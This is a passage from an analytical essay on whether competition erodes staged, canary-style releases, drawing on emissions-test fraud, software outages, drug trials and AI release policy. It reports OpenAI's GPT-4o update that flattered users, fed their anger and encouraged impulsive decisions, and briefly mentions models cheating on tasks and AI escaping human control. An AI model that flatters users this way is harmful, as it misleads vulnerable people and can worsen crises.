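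Other scientists eventually repaired most of the damage by mapping the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs, at about $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. They argue that it would have been cheaper for the first teams to slow down. A clan that releases an update early and fixes it later also risks spending more on repairs than it would have spent on a slower release.

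### Lenient emissions tests

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't attract customers by charging less. Most drivers want a pass, and a garage that gives them one can hope to get their repair work for years. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars.

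Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so this small rise means that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival seemed to raise the pass rate about three times as much as the average rival did, and the rate kept rising until there were five or six. Bennett and colleagues estimate that garages would have failed at least 39,000 more cars over the four years if none had had a rival that close.

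Garages near each other might differ from isolated ones in many other ways, and the researchers say their results do not definitively establish cause. But several details fit the explanation that garages were competing for customers. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not pass more of them when other garages were nearby. Nearby rivals also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Overall, drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

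The effect also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets some indicators, which take a good deal of driving to become ready again. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators not ready, and newer cars with only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The rivals were just as close in both cases, so a slightly stricter test may have removed most of the effect of competition.

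New garages reacted about four times as strongly to rivals as established ones did. They had few regular customers and could not offer a cheap introductory price. Of the new garages, 40% closed within a year and another 34% the year after. Bennett and colleagues point out that a fine or a suspension would have hurt new garages most, but this did not make them more careful when they had competition.

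All of this happened under a law that required strict testing. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some of them undercover, and revoked or suspended 175 licences. Competition between neighbouring garages was not the main cause of leniency, and even a garage owner with no rivals nearby wants to keep customers happy. Earlier studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed, far more than a few extra rivals could account for.

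The people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver uses. Similarly, a client who wanted flattering accounts might prefer a clan of accountants whose latest training had made them less inquisitive, and the client's lenders would bear the loss. Clients who had to pay the penalties for wrong tax returns would want a careful clan. Unlike the garages, clans could also win business by competing on price.

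### Trades where competition improved care

Competition can also improve service, because customers leave a firm that treats them badly. Bennett and colleagues review research in which supermarkets and car dealers with more competitors kept more goods in stock. They also cite work on airlines as evidence that competition encourages punctuality. Results vary even for stock levels, since other studies found that factories and retailers with more competition held less.

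CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study that linked competition to less corporate misconduct. Firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. They were also more likely to tie executives' pay to environmental and social goals. Firms that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. That makes sense if customers with no alternative have to put up with a firm's misconduct.

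That works only if customers find out. Passengers know at once that a flight is late, but mothers of sick children rarely learn which garage passed a dirty car. The accountants' clients would see wrong returns only after a tax inspector had found them, and they would never see the canary group. If only one update in a hundred has a serious fault, a clan that never stages could go through dozens of updates without a failure. Unless somebody inspected it, its clients could not tell it from a careful clan until it failed.

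The number of firms may matter less than how they compete. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a model that markets with many small firms need not be prone to misconduct if the firms respond to newcomers by finding niches, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. Hanson expects clans to specialise, which would give them niches. Managers deciding whether to try an untested change on a million copies of themselves would probably have an emotional response.

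### Comparing the laboratory with the field

Fernández Domingos and Han gave every pair the same rules, so differences like those between city and rural garages could not affect their results, but their players had little at stake. Each received £2 plus a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work against a stranger. The scientists were competing for their reputations, and the garages for repair work that could be worth over $2,000 a year per car. If large stakes make people think harder, the players may have chosen more haphazardly than a clan's managers would.

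The experiment also varied the danger and kept the competition constant, while the field studies compared more competition with less. The field studies are therefore more useful for testing the claim that competition erodes care, although nobody assigned the rivals at random. The protein study is probably the stronger of the two because it has a comparison group with different incentives and a survey with random assignment.

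None of the studies measured staged exposure. A lower-quality protein structure could result from shorter checking, less careful checking or a poor experiment, and only shorter checking resembles a shorter canary window. The emissions study is about firms that ignored a bad result, much as a clan's managers might release an update after the canary group finds a fault. A clan could do this while keeping both its canary group and its window.

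The field studies found that care eroded gradually under competition, rather than collapsing as some race models predict for large numbers of rivals. Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts almost no safety with a thousand teams, yet competing scientists still did most of their checking and most garages kept failing dirty cars. Both groups had reasons to be careful, such as journal reviewers or the threat of losing a licence, and most could survive losing a race or a customer.

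New garages often could not survive for long, so they are the closest parallel here to clans whose wages barely cover their rent. If such clans reacted to rivals as new garages did, estimates based on established garages would be about four times too low. In Hanson's forecast, where many emulations earn two or three times their rent, the established garages are probably the better comparison.

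## Software updates sent to every machine at once

Unlike the scientists and garage owners, companies that run large fleets of identical machines decide many times a day how to release an update, and several have published detailed accounts of releases that went wrong. Their fleets are the closest thing to a clan that anyone can observe, because the machines run the same program and share its faults, and a few engineers can change all of them within seconds. Emulated accountants would be less alike than servers, so a fault might spare some of them. But a bad update might also leave an accountant making small errors for a long time, which would be harder to notice than a crashed server.

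### A security file that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike sells security software, called a sensor, that businesses install on their computers to detect intruders. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its Windows customers a small file meant to collect data on possible new attack methods. Computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected about 8.5 million machines. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

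CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company changed its sensors. New versions of the sensor went to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could keep chosen machines one or two versions behind. The files that describe what suspicious behaviour looks like went through none of these stages. They contain settings and no program code, and CrowdStrike designed them for reacting quickly to new attacks. An automatic validator checked each file, and then every sensor could download it. A business that had kept its most important servers on an older version of the sensor got the July file as soon as everyone else, unless that version dated from before the end of February.

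The underlying fault had been in the sensor since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a feature in that month's version was defined with 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. This caused no problems at first because the test files and the first four real ones accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it. The July release was the first to require a particular value there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The validator had passed the file because it was also written for 21 inputs.

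CrowdStrike says it released the file because of the original test in March, its trust in the validator, and the success of four earlier files. But the new file used a field that none of those four had used, so their success was no evidence about that field. A canary group would have revealed the fault almost at once, probably within ten minutes on a thousand machines, because a computer crashed the next time the sensor applied the new file to ordinary activity.

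### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company released software at the time. Each new version first handled employees' own traffic, then traffic for a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. If something looked wrong at any stage, the system automatically reverted to the old version. But changes to configuration, the settings that control how the software behaves, reached data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds.

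One of these settings was a file that helped Cloudflare recognise bots, which are automated programs that visit websites. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed who could see certain tables in the database. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that the query then began to return duplicate rows, which doubled the file's size. The software that read the file could handle 200 entries, which had seemed plenty when the file used about 60. The new file exceeded that limit and crashed the software, and a large part of the web showed error pages. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

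The engineers were changing the database one part at a time. This didn't contain the fault, because any part they had already changed could produce a bad file that went to every machine. It also made the fault harder to find. The network got a good or bad file depending on which part of the database had answered the query, so it kept failing and recovering, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. A clan could make the same mistake if it tried an update on the few accountants who write guidance for all the others, because every copy would be reading the work of that small canary group.

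The fault also spread to other products. Cloudflare's login page used a bot check that had stopped working, so many customers could not log in to change their settings during the outage.

The second outage came 17 days later. Researchers had just disclosed a serious security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites, so Cloudflare wanted its firewall to examine more of each request to block attacks. Cloudflare (2025) released this change in stages. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger requests. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off through the configuration system. Nobody had ever turned off a rule of that type this way, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Within a minute, sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic were returning errors, which continued for about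 25 minutes.

Cloudflare had rolled out the urgent change gradually, but it sent out the trivial one instantly because it treated that change as configuration. After the first outage, the company had announced that it would stage configuration changes too, but it had not finished the work.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one during both outages. In November the new version crashed. The old one kept serving pages but rated every visitor as a likely bot, which shut real people out of sites that blocked bots. In December only the old version failed. The unfinished move happened to limit the damage, which suggests that a clan might gain some protection by always keeping some members on an older state.

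Google, whose engineers wrote the chapter on canary releases, had a similar failure that June (report quoted in Willison, 2025). It had released new code for checking usage quotas one region at a time, but nothing triggered the faulty part during the rollout. Two weeks later someone entered a policy with blank fields, the system copied it around the world within seconds, and the faulty code ran everywhere.

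All of these companies released their programs in stages but did not do the same for the data those programs read. For a clan, the equivalent might be a price list or a memo from head office, which few managers would think of as an update.

### Updates that passed their trials

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a canary group. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version went through sets of test questions, safety tests, conversations with in-house experts, and a comparison with the old version among a small number of users. The users liked the new version. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April.

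The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI watched it for two more days, decided it was not behaving as intended, and on 28 April began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial failed because of what it measured. OpenAI looked at how often users gave an answer a thumbs-up, which version they preferred and how much they used it. People tend to like flattery, so the fault improved the results. Testing a larger group would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. In the earlier calculation, the chance of catching this fault was close to zero, although the trial ran as planned. A clan that judged its canary accountants by client satisfaction could just as easily approve an update that made them too willing to accept doubtful deductions.

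OpenAI had also tested each change in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance.

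Restoring the old version fixed only part of the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI kept it because an older one would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases were not confined to the few days when the withdrawn version was live. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so this slower harm went largely unmeasured, and restoring an earlier version could not undo it.

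A staged release can also miss a fault that appears only after the checks. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service similar to Cloudflare's network, sent out its customers' settings in stages and checked the servers' health at each one. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain why it still failed on 29 October 2025. The faulty settings did their damage during a clean-up task that ran after the health checks, so they passed every stage and reached servers worldwide. By then the system had recorded them as the last known good settings, so automatic rollback could not remove the fault. Servers had to rebuild their settings from scratch, which took about four and a half hours.

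Three weeks earlier, the same safeguards had blocked a bad set of data at the canary stage. Engineers who were cleaning up by hand bypassed the block, and the service became partly unavailable in Europe and Africa.

Even a pause for safety can undo staging if the delayed updates all start when it ends. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the company temporarily halted operating-system updates to a group of network gateways. When the halt expired on 30 September 2026, many of the waiting updates started within a short time, and the restarts overwhelmed a service that all the gateways in a region depended on. A clan that stopped all updates after a scare would also have to be careful how it released the backlog.

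### Staging adopted after a failure

CrowdStrike voluntarily adopted staged release while its rivals were still in business, which suggests that competition does not make the loss of staging inevitable. By 6 August 2024, less than three weeks after the crash, it had added a canary stage for the files it used to send everywhere at once. Files that pass go to successively larger groups, with time to gather data after each step, and customers can choose when and where to receive them. Microsoft later made gradual release a condition of its partner programme for security companies. In Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), a CrowdStrike executive says that the company has met all the new standards.

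It took a second failure for Cloudflare to temporarily freeze all changes to its network and give fixing the problem priority over all other work. By May 2026, it was sending out most of its configuration changes in stages, watching the network as they spread and reversing them automatically if something broke. Its software now keeps using the previous file if it receives one it can't read.

Some Cloudflare teams could have released their configuration in stages before the outages, but only with a lot of work by each team. Cloudflare's main fix was Snapstone, a shared tool that packages any setting and releases it gradually. This is encouraging for clans because it suggests that teams resisted staging partly because it was inconvenient, and a company can remove that inconvenience once for everybody.

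Staging also proved compatible with frequent updates. The system that runs customers' own programs on Cloudflare's network went through more than 50 deployments in one week. Each spread in waves, often overlapping with the deployments before and after it. Customers on the free plan get changes first, and the most critical parts of the system get them more slowly. A clan could overlap its canary windows in the same way, but it would then have to work out which of several updates had caused a fault.

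Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, which Cloudflare (2026) attributes to a change made under the same safety programme. The change was meant to automate the removal of customers' internet addresses from its service, which staff did by hand. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes the irony that reliability work contributed to an outage.

OpenAI already had a canary group, so it changed how it decides whether to release a model. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the trial figures look good, and to test specifically for flattery.

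It is harder to tell how long such caution lasts. The best evidence is from Azure Front Door, because Microsoft has published its rollout times. Before the outages of October 2025, customers' settings took 5 to 10 minutes to reach the whole network, which was normal in the industry. Microsoft then raised the time to about 45 minutes. By March 2026 it was down to about 20, and Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) hoped in *Azure Front Door* to reach 15 by the end of April. Microsoft's undated *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* gives a time of up to 15 minutes.

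The argument from competition predicts that the window would shrink like this as memories of the accident faded. But Microsoft had also improved its checks. Every server now runs a spare process, nicknamed Food Taster, which loads new settings before the processes that serve customers do. When engineers deliberately fed it a faulty setting in January 2026, it crashed, and the system stopped the update within about five seconds. With that protection, a 20-minute rollout may well be safer than the 45-minute one was. A 15-minute rollout would also still be longer than the old norm.

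In *Any timeline when AFD cache purges be back to normal?*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Mustafaev (2026) complained that clearing out-of-date pages from the network now took 20 minutes, compared with at most a minute on Amazon's rival service, CloudFront, and asked whether he should switch. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft appeared to be putting stability first, and that moving made sense if he really needed the speed. This is only one customer's complaint, but it is the most direct sign in any of these cases that a company can lose business by being cautious.

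### Attackers, convenience and rivals

The claim about clans is that rivals would force them to hurry, whereas CrowdStrike and Cloudflare mostly cite attackers as their reason for speed. Prince writes that the bot file has to go out frequently and rapidly because attackers change their tactics quickly. Cloudflare would face that pressure even if it had no competitors, and emulations who feared that thieves might copy their minds would face it too.

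The need to respond quickly to attackers doesn't fully explain the lack of stages, though. Azure Front Door also distributes lists of attack signatures and suspicious addresses, but sends them through several stages with more than 12 hours of observation. Those lists may stay useful for longer than Cloudflare's bot file, but the difference between 12 hours and a few seconds is very large. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes to its network are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". CrowdStrike's file was a routine release to collect data, not a response to an attack under way. Both companies seem to have built a fast path for emergencies and then used it for everything because it was available. The switch that caused Cloudflare's second outage is the clearest example.

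Market competition may still have shaped these systems earlier. Cloudflare lets customers change their own settings worldwide in seconds, and a network that took an hour would be harder to sell. Cloudflare's engineers used the same system for their own changes. Competition could therefore have contributed to the outage even if nobody was responding to a rival that day, but the published accounts don't show how much.

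The commercial motive is strongest in OpenAI's case. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success by April 2025. Four employees told them that users in the trial were more likely to come back daily to the version that OpenAI chose. The team responsible for the model's tone objected to its flattery, but OpenAI gave more weight to the figures. Even a company without rivals would want its customers to return, so this is weaker evidence about competition than it first appears. The most explicit statement about competition came six months later, so it cannot explain the April decision. The head of ChatGPT told staff that they faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and a memo linked to that message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

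OpenAI's managers also ran the trial with a canary group, but they gave too little weight to a warning about the version the group was using. They were more like the lenient garages than like a clan that updates every copy at once.

### What famous failures leave out

These cases are well known because they went badly, which makes them a poor guide to how often unstaged updates fail. A file every five minutes comes to more than 100,000 a year, and by Prince's account Cloudflare had not had an outage that stopped most of its core traffic since 2019, so nearly all of the files it sent to every machine at once must have been harmless. The failures show how large a loss can be, but the break-even calculation also needs the probability of a fault, which may be tiny for some kinds of update. A manager who has released thousands of files without trouble can reasonably expect the next one to work,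 which also makes it easy to leave out the canary stage.

Staging's successes are just as hard to see. When a canary group catches a fault, a few machines malfunction for a few minutes and nobody outside the company hears about it. The 155 critical failures that Microsoft's monitoring system caught early are a rare published count. Small failures mostly go unreported as well. Cloudflare wrote up an error in January 2026 that caused one router in Miami to announce some network routes it should not have. But Surfing Complexity describes Cloudflare's public incident reports as the most detailed in the industry, so other companies' small failures are probably less visible.

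Companies that never had a famous failure are also missing, including some of CrowdStrike's competitors. SentinelOne says in Microsoft's announcement that it has followed safe deployment practices for years, and Microsoft releases updates to its own security product in stages. If both companies stage urgent files as well as new versions of the software, staging survived among firms competing with CrowdStrike for customers. But SentinelOne had an obvious interest in sounding careful, and it does not specify in its statement whether its practices cover urgent files.

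The most serious gap in the record is the lack of evidence about staging that erodes gradually. A company that shortened its canary windows a little every year, and was lucky, would have no outage to explain and would publish nothing. The record therefore contains companies that adopted staging after a disaster but hardly any that may have quietly let it lapse. Those that adopted it were also responding to failures that customers noticed within minutes and could trace to one supplier. A clan whose mistakes surfaced only in tax inspections long afterwards would be under much less pressure to add a canary group.

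Companies also write most of these accounts themselves, and admitting that they hurried because of attackers is less embarrassing than admitting that they hurried because of rivals. In its own account, OpenAI said it released the update because users in the trial had responded well. The role of daily return visits became public because employees talked to reporters. Commercial pressure was probably behind more hasty releases than the published record shows.

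## What norms and rules have achieved elsewhere

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare began staging their riskiest updates after public failures, without a regulator ordering them to. An industry that wants such care before the first failure needs a norm or a rule, and these vary widely in strength. American chemical companies signed a code that carried no penalties. Drug companies break federal law if they sell a new medicine without trials and approval. AI developers in 2026 fall in between. They have publicly promised to take precautions while competing hard with each other, and the US government has pressured them with little law to rely on.

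### A chemical industry code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies elsewhere feared that the public would blame the whole industry and that governments would pass strict laws. In the late 1980s the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members signed principles and agreed to follow six codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. They graded their own progress and reported it to the association. In the programme's early years, the association did not require outside inspection and expelled nobody for falling short.

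The code could still have worked through reputation and peer pressure. King and Lenox (2000) tested this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using 1987 to 1996 data from a federal register in which plants must report their toxic chemical releases. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant's releases with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Chemical firms that had not joined the programme were the comparison group.

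Members improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Because pollution was falling across the industry, the members' figures alone would have made the programme look successful. Heavier polluters had been more likely to join, and they should have had more cheap improvements left to make, so the result reflects even worse on the programme. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

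Firms chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed in ways the data did not show. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and got an even less favourable result. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other firms.

The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership made accidents about 69% less likely. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the firm's own plant and makes the news, whereas neighbours seldom notice a little extra pollution and can rarely trace it. The code seems to have helped firms do what was already in their interest. A voluntary code on staged updates might likewise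 reduce faults that hurt the firm itself but do little about those that mostly hurt others.

Penalties also affect which firms join a programme. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared programmes run by four trade associations. The forestry programme, whose association had expelled members for not complying, attracted cleaner firms, while Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, attracted dirtier ones. The chemical association later required its members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

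### Phased drug trials

American drug companies once decided for themselves how much to test. In 1937 one of them dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and shipped it without checking whether the mixture was toxic. More than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required proof that drugs worked and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more control over trials on people.

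A company now has to apply to the FDA before giving a new drug to anyone, and then wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. In Phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose, usually in healthy volunteers. In Phase 2, they give the drug to patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. In Phase 3, they compare it with an existing treatment or a placebo in a much larger group. The group sizes and phase lengths in this table are the FDA's typical figures. The failure rates come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report by the trade group BIO and two research firms.

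| Stage | People who take part | Usual length | Share of drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | 48% |
| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | 71% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 42% |
| FDA review | no new patients | about 8 to 12 months | 9% |

Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 52 reach phase 2, 15 reach phase 3 and 8 reach the market. Many of the others are harmless but don't work, and companies drop some for commercial reasons. With failure rates this high, drug companies would gain from running some trials even if the law didn't require them. The law matters most for the later trials, which are long and expensive, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to skip them.

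Staging also matters within a single trial phase. In March 2006, researchers in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to people for the first time, dosing six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. All six became seriously ill within hours, although monkeys had tolerated doses hundreds of times larger. The British government's expert group later recommended that researchers testing such drugs dose one person first and wait before dosing the next. The first volunteer's symptoms began after roughly an hour, so a wait of two hours would probably have spared the other five.

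Even phase 3 trials miss rare harms. If all 3,000 people in a trial take the drug, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. For a side effect that affects one in 10,000, the chance is only 26%.

This waiting is expensive. BIO's report puts the average time from the start of phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, estimated that a company spends $1.4 billion for each drug it gets approved, including the cost of failures. The return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime adds $1.2 billion, so nearly half the total is the cost of time. These estimates rely on confidential company data, and critics think they are too high. Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2024) estimated that each day of delay loses about $500,000 in sales and adds $40,000 in trial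 costs. Delays to good drugs also harm patients.

Companies put up with this because they have no lawful way around it. The law makes the company produce the evidence, because the FDA would usually act too late if it had to prove a drug harmful first. It would also be hard to sell an unapproved drug in secret, because doctors have to prescribe it and pharmacies have to stock it. The FDA can seize the product or ask a court to stop the sales, and the government can prosecute. The rule covers everyone who wants American customers, including foreign companies, so a careful firm doesn't lose business to a rival that skipped phase 3.

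Drug companies still race to finish their trials first, but since 1984 they have been able to recover up to five years of the patent life they lose to trials and review, so they lose less by waiting. Few other safety rules compensate firms for the delay they impose.

Regulators have shortened the phases of drug trials several times. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists argued that dying patients could not wait for full trials. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness on early evidence, such as a laboratory measurement that probably predicts a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit with a further trial, which can take years. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. The follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023.

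During the Covid-19 pandemic, Pfizer and BioNTech overlapped the phases of their vaccine trials and started making doses before they knew the results. They went from the first volunteers to emergency authorisation in less than eight months. They still tried the vaccine on small groups first, and the FDA wanted at least half the participants in the final phase to have been observed for two months after their last dose. Heart inflammation, a rare side effect that mainly affects young men, was discovered only after millions of people had received the vaccine.

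The pressure for these changes came mainly from patients and a public emergency, rather than from competition between companies. The regulator decided how much caution to give up, and no company could gain an advantage by shortening the phases on its own.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

AI developers have no equivalent of the FDA, but in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6, its newest group of models. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, which were worried about how people could use the model's hacking skills. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

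The limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would use the release to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse without getting in the way of legitimate work. A canary group serves the same purpose. But the behavior of trusted partners is a poor guide to what criminals will try, so OpenAI relied for that on outside testers and on its own models, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing time to look for ways around the safeguards.

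OpenAI complied with the request but said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that developers earn back much of the enormous cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. If that period lasts four months, a 13-day delay uses up about a tenth of it.

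The delay lasted 13 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, and Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the government, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports. He did not list the changes there, so it is hard to tell how much the wait achieved. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the same week.

It is also unclear how voluntary the delay was. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain that an executive order of 2 June had told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to new models. The scheme did not exist yet, but earlier in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, cut off foreign access to two of its best models. Anthropic disputed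 the order but obeyed it. OpenAI may well have concluded that if it refused a request, the government would order it to comply.

Roytburg and Nolan quote critics who call this a backdoor licensing regime. The government had published no criteria and offered no appeal, so it could favour one company over another. The two companies did face different restrictions. A drug company knows before it starts what evidence the FDA will require and that its rivals must supply the same. OpenAI had no such assurance. A company that expects to wait while others sell has more reason to resist the next request.

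### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. Five of the companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) develop leading AI models, and the sixth, Nvidia, makes most of the chips. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further layers of control. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

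The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not require the companies to publish the audits or limit how fast they develop new models. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race, because companies would still gain as much by speeding up. The accord could still make each AI model safer, though the companies in his model of the race would offset part of that gain by speeding up. In his model, if safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their old pace, but only to 66% if they sped up.

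Gan also writes that adding a voluntary speed limit to the accord would not help, since each laboratory would gain by breaking it. The accord allows for its controls to become law later, but each company would still choose its own speed. A common speed limit would also run into competition law, because rivals who agree to hold back development may look like a cartel. Gan notes that even the regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

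The prediction follows largely from how Gan set up the model, which assumes that laboratories care about profits and their own survival and can't shame or punish one another. Events since September fit the prediction only partly. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety requirements, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report. No penalty forced OpenAI to do this. But one postponed release does not mean the industry has slowed, and the accord did not require the postponement.

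### Waiting before AI improves AI

Two months after the accord, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for a law on advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They included risk assessments, compulsory testing and outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. He also proposed slowing recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to improve the next generation of models. A company that trained a markedly more capable model would have to wait before using it this way, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

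Anthropic said it would unilaterally try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. InfoQ reports that the company may still use the model for safety research during the wait. Its CEO, Amodei, argues that even 14 days prevents the tightest loop, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

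This differs from staged exposure because no small group tries the model on capability research first. Anthropic came closer with another step, limiting internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring, according to InfoQ. It also delayed the public release of some models until it had better tools for detecting misuse.

Unlike a delayed launch, a wait before internal research lets the company keep selling the model. It therefore doesn't use up the few months in which, by Ball's account, a model earns back its cost. The wait does slow the company's research, and two groups have estimated by how much.

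In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation has to wait. It is still small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

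The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland's median estimate is that this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

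Both sets of estimates measure how much a wait delays the arrival of powerful AI. Neither covers how much testers can learn about a new model in that time, which is what matters for catching faults. Two weeks might be long enough to discover that a model cheats on its tasks, but far too short to discover a problem that appears only after months of use. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would also be useful practice for longer ones.

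The statistician Olle Häggström is far more critical. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if only six generations of models remain before AI escapes human control, six 14-day waits would delay that by less than three months. His main objection is that Anthropic is unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

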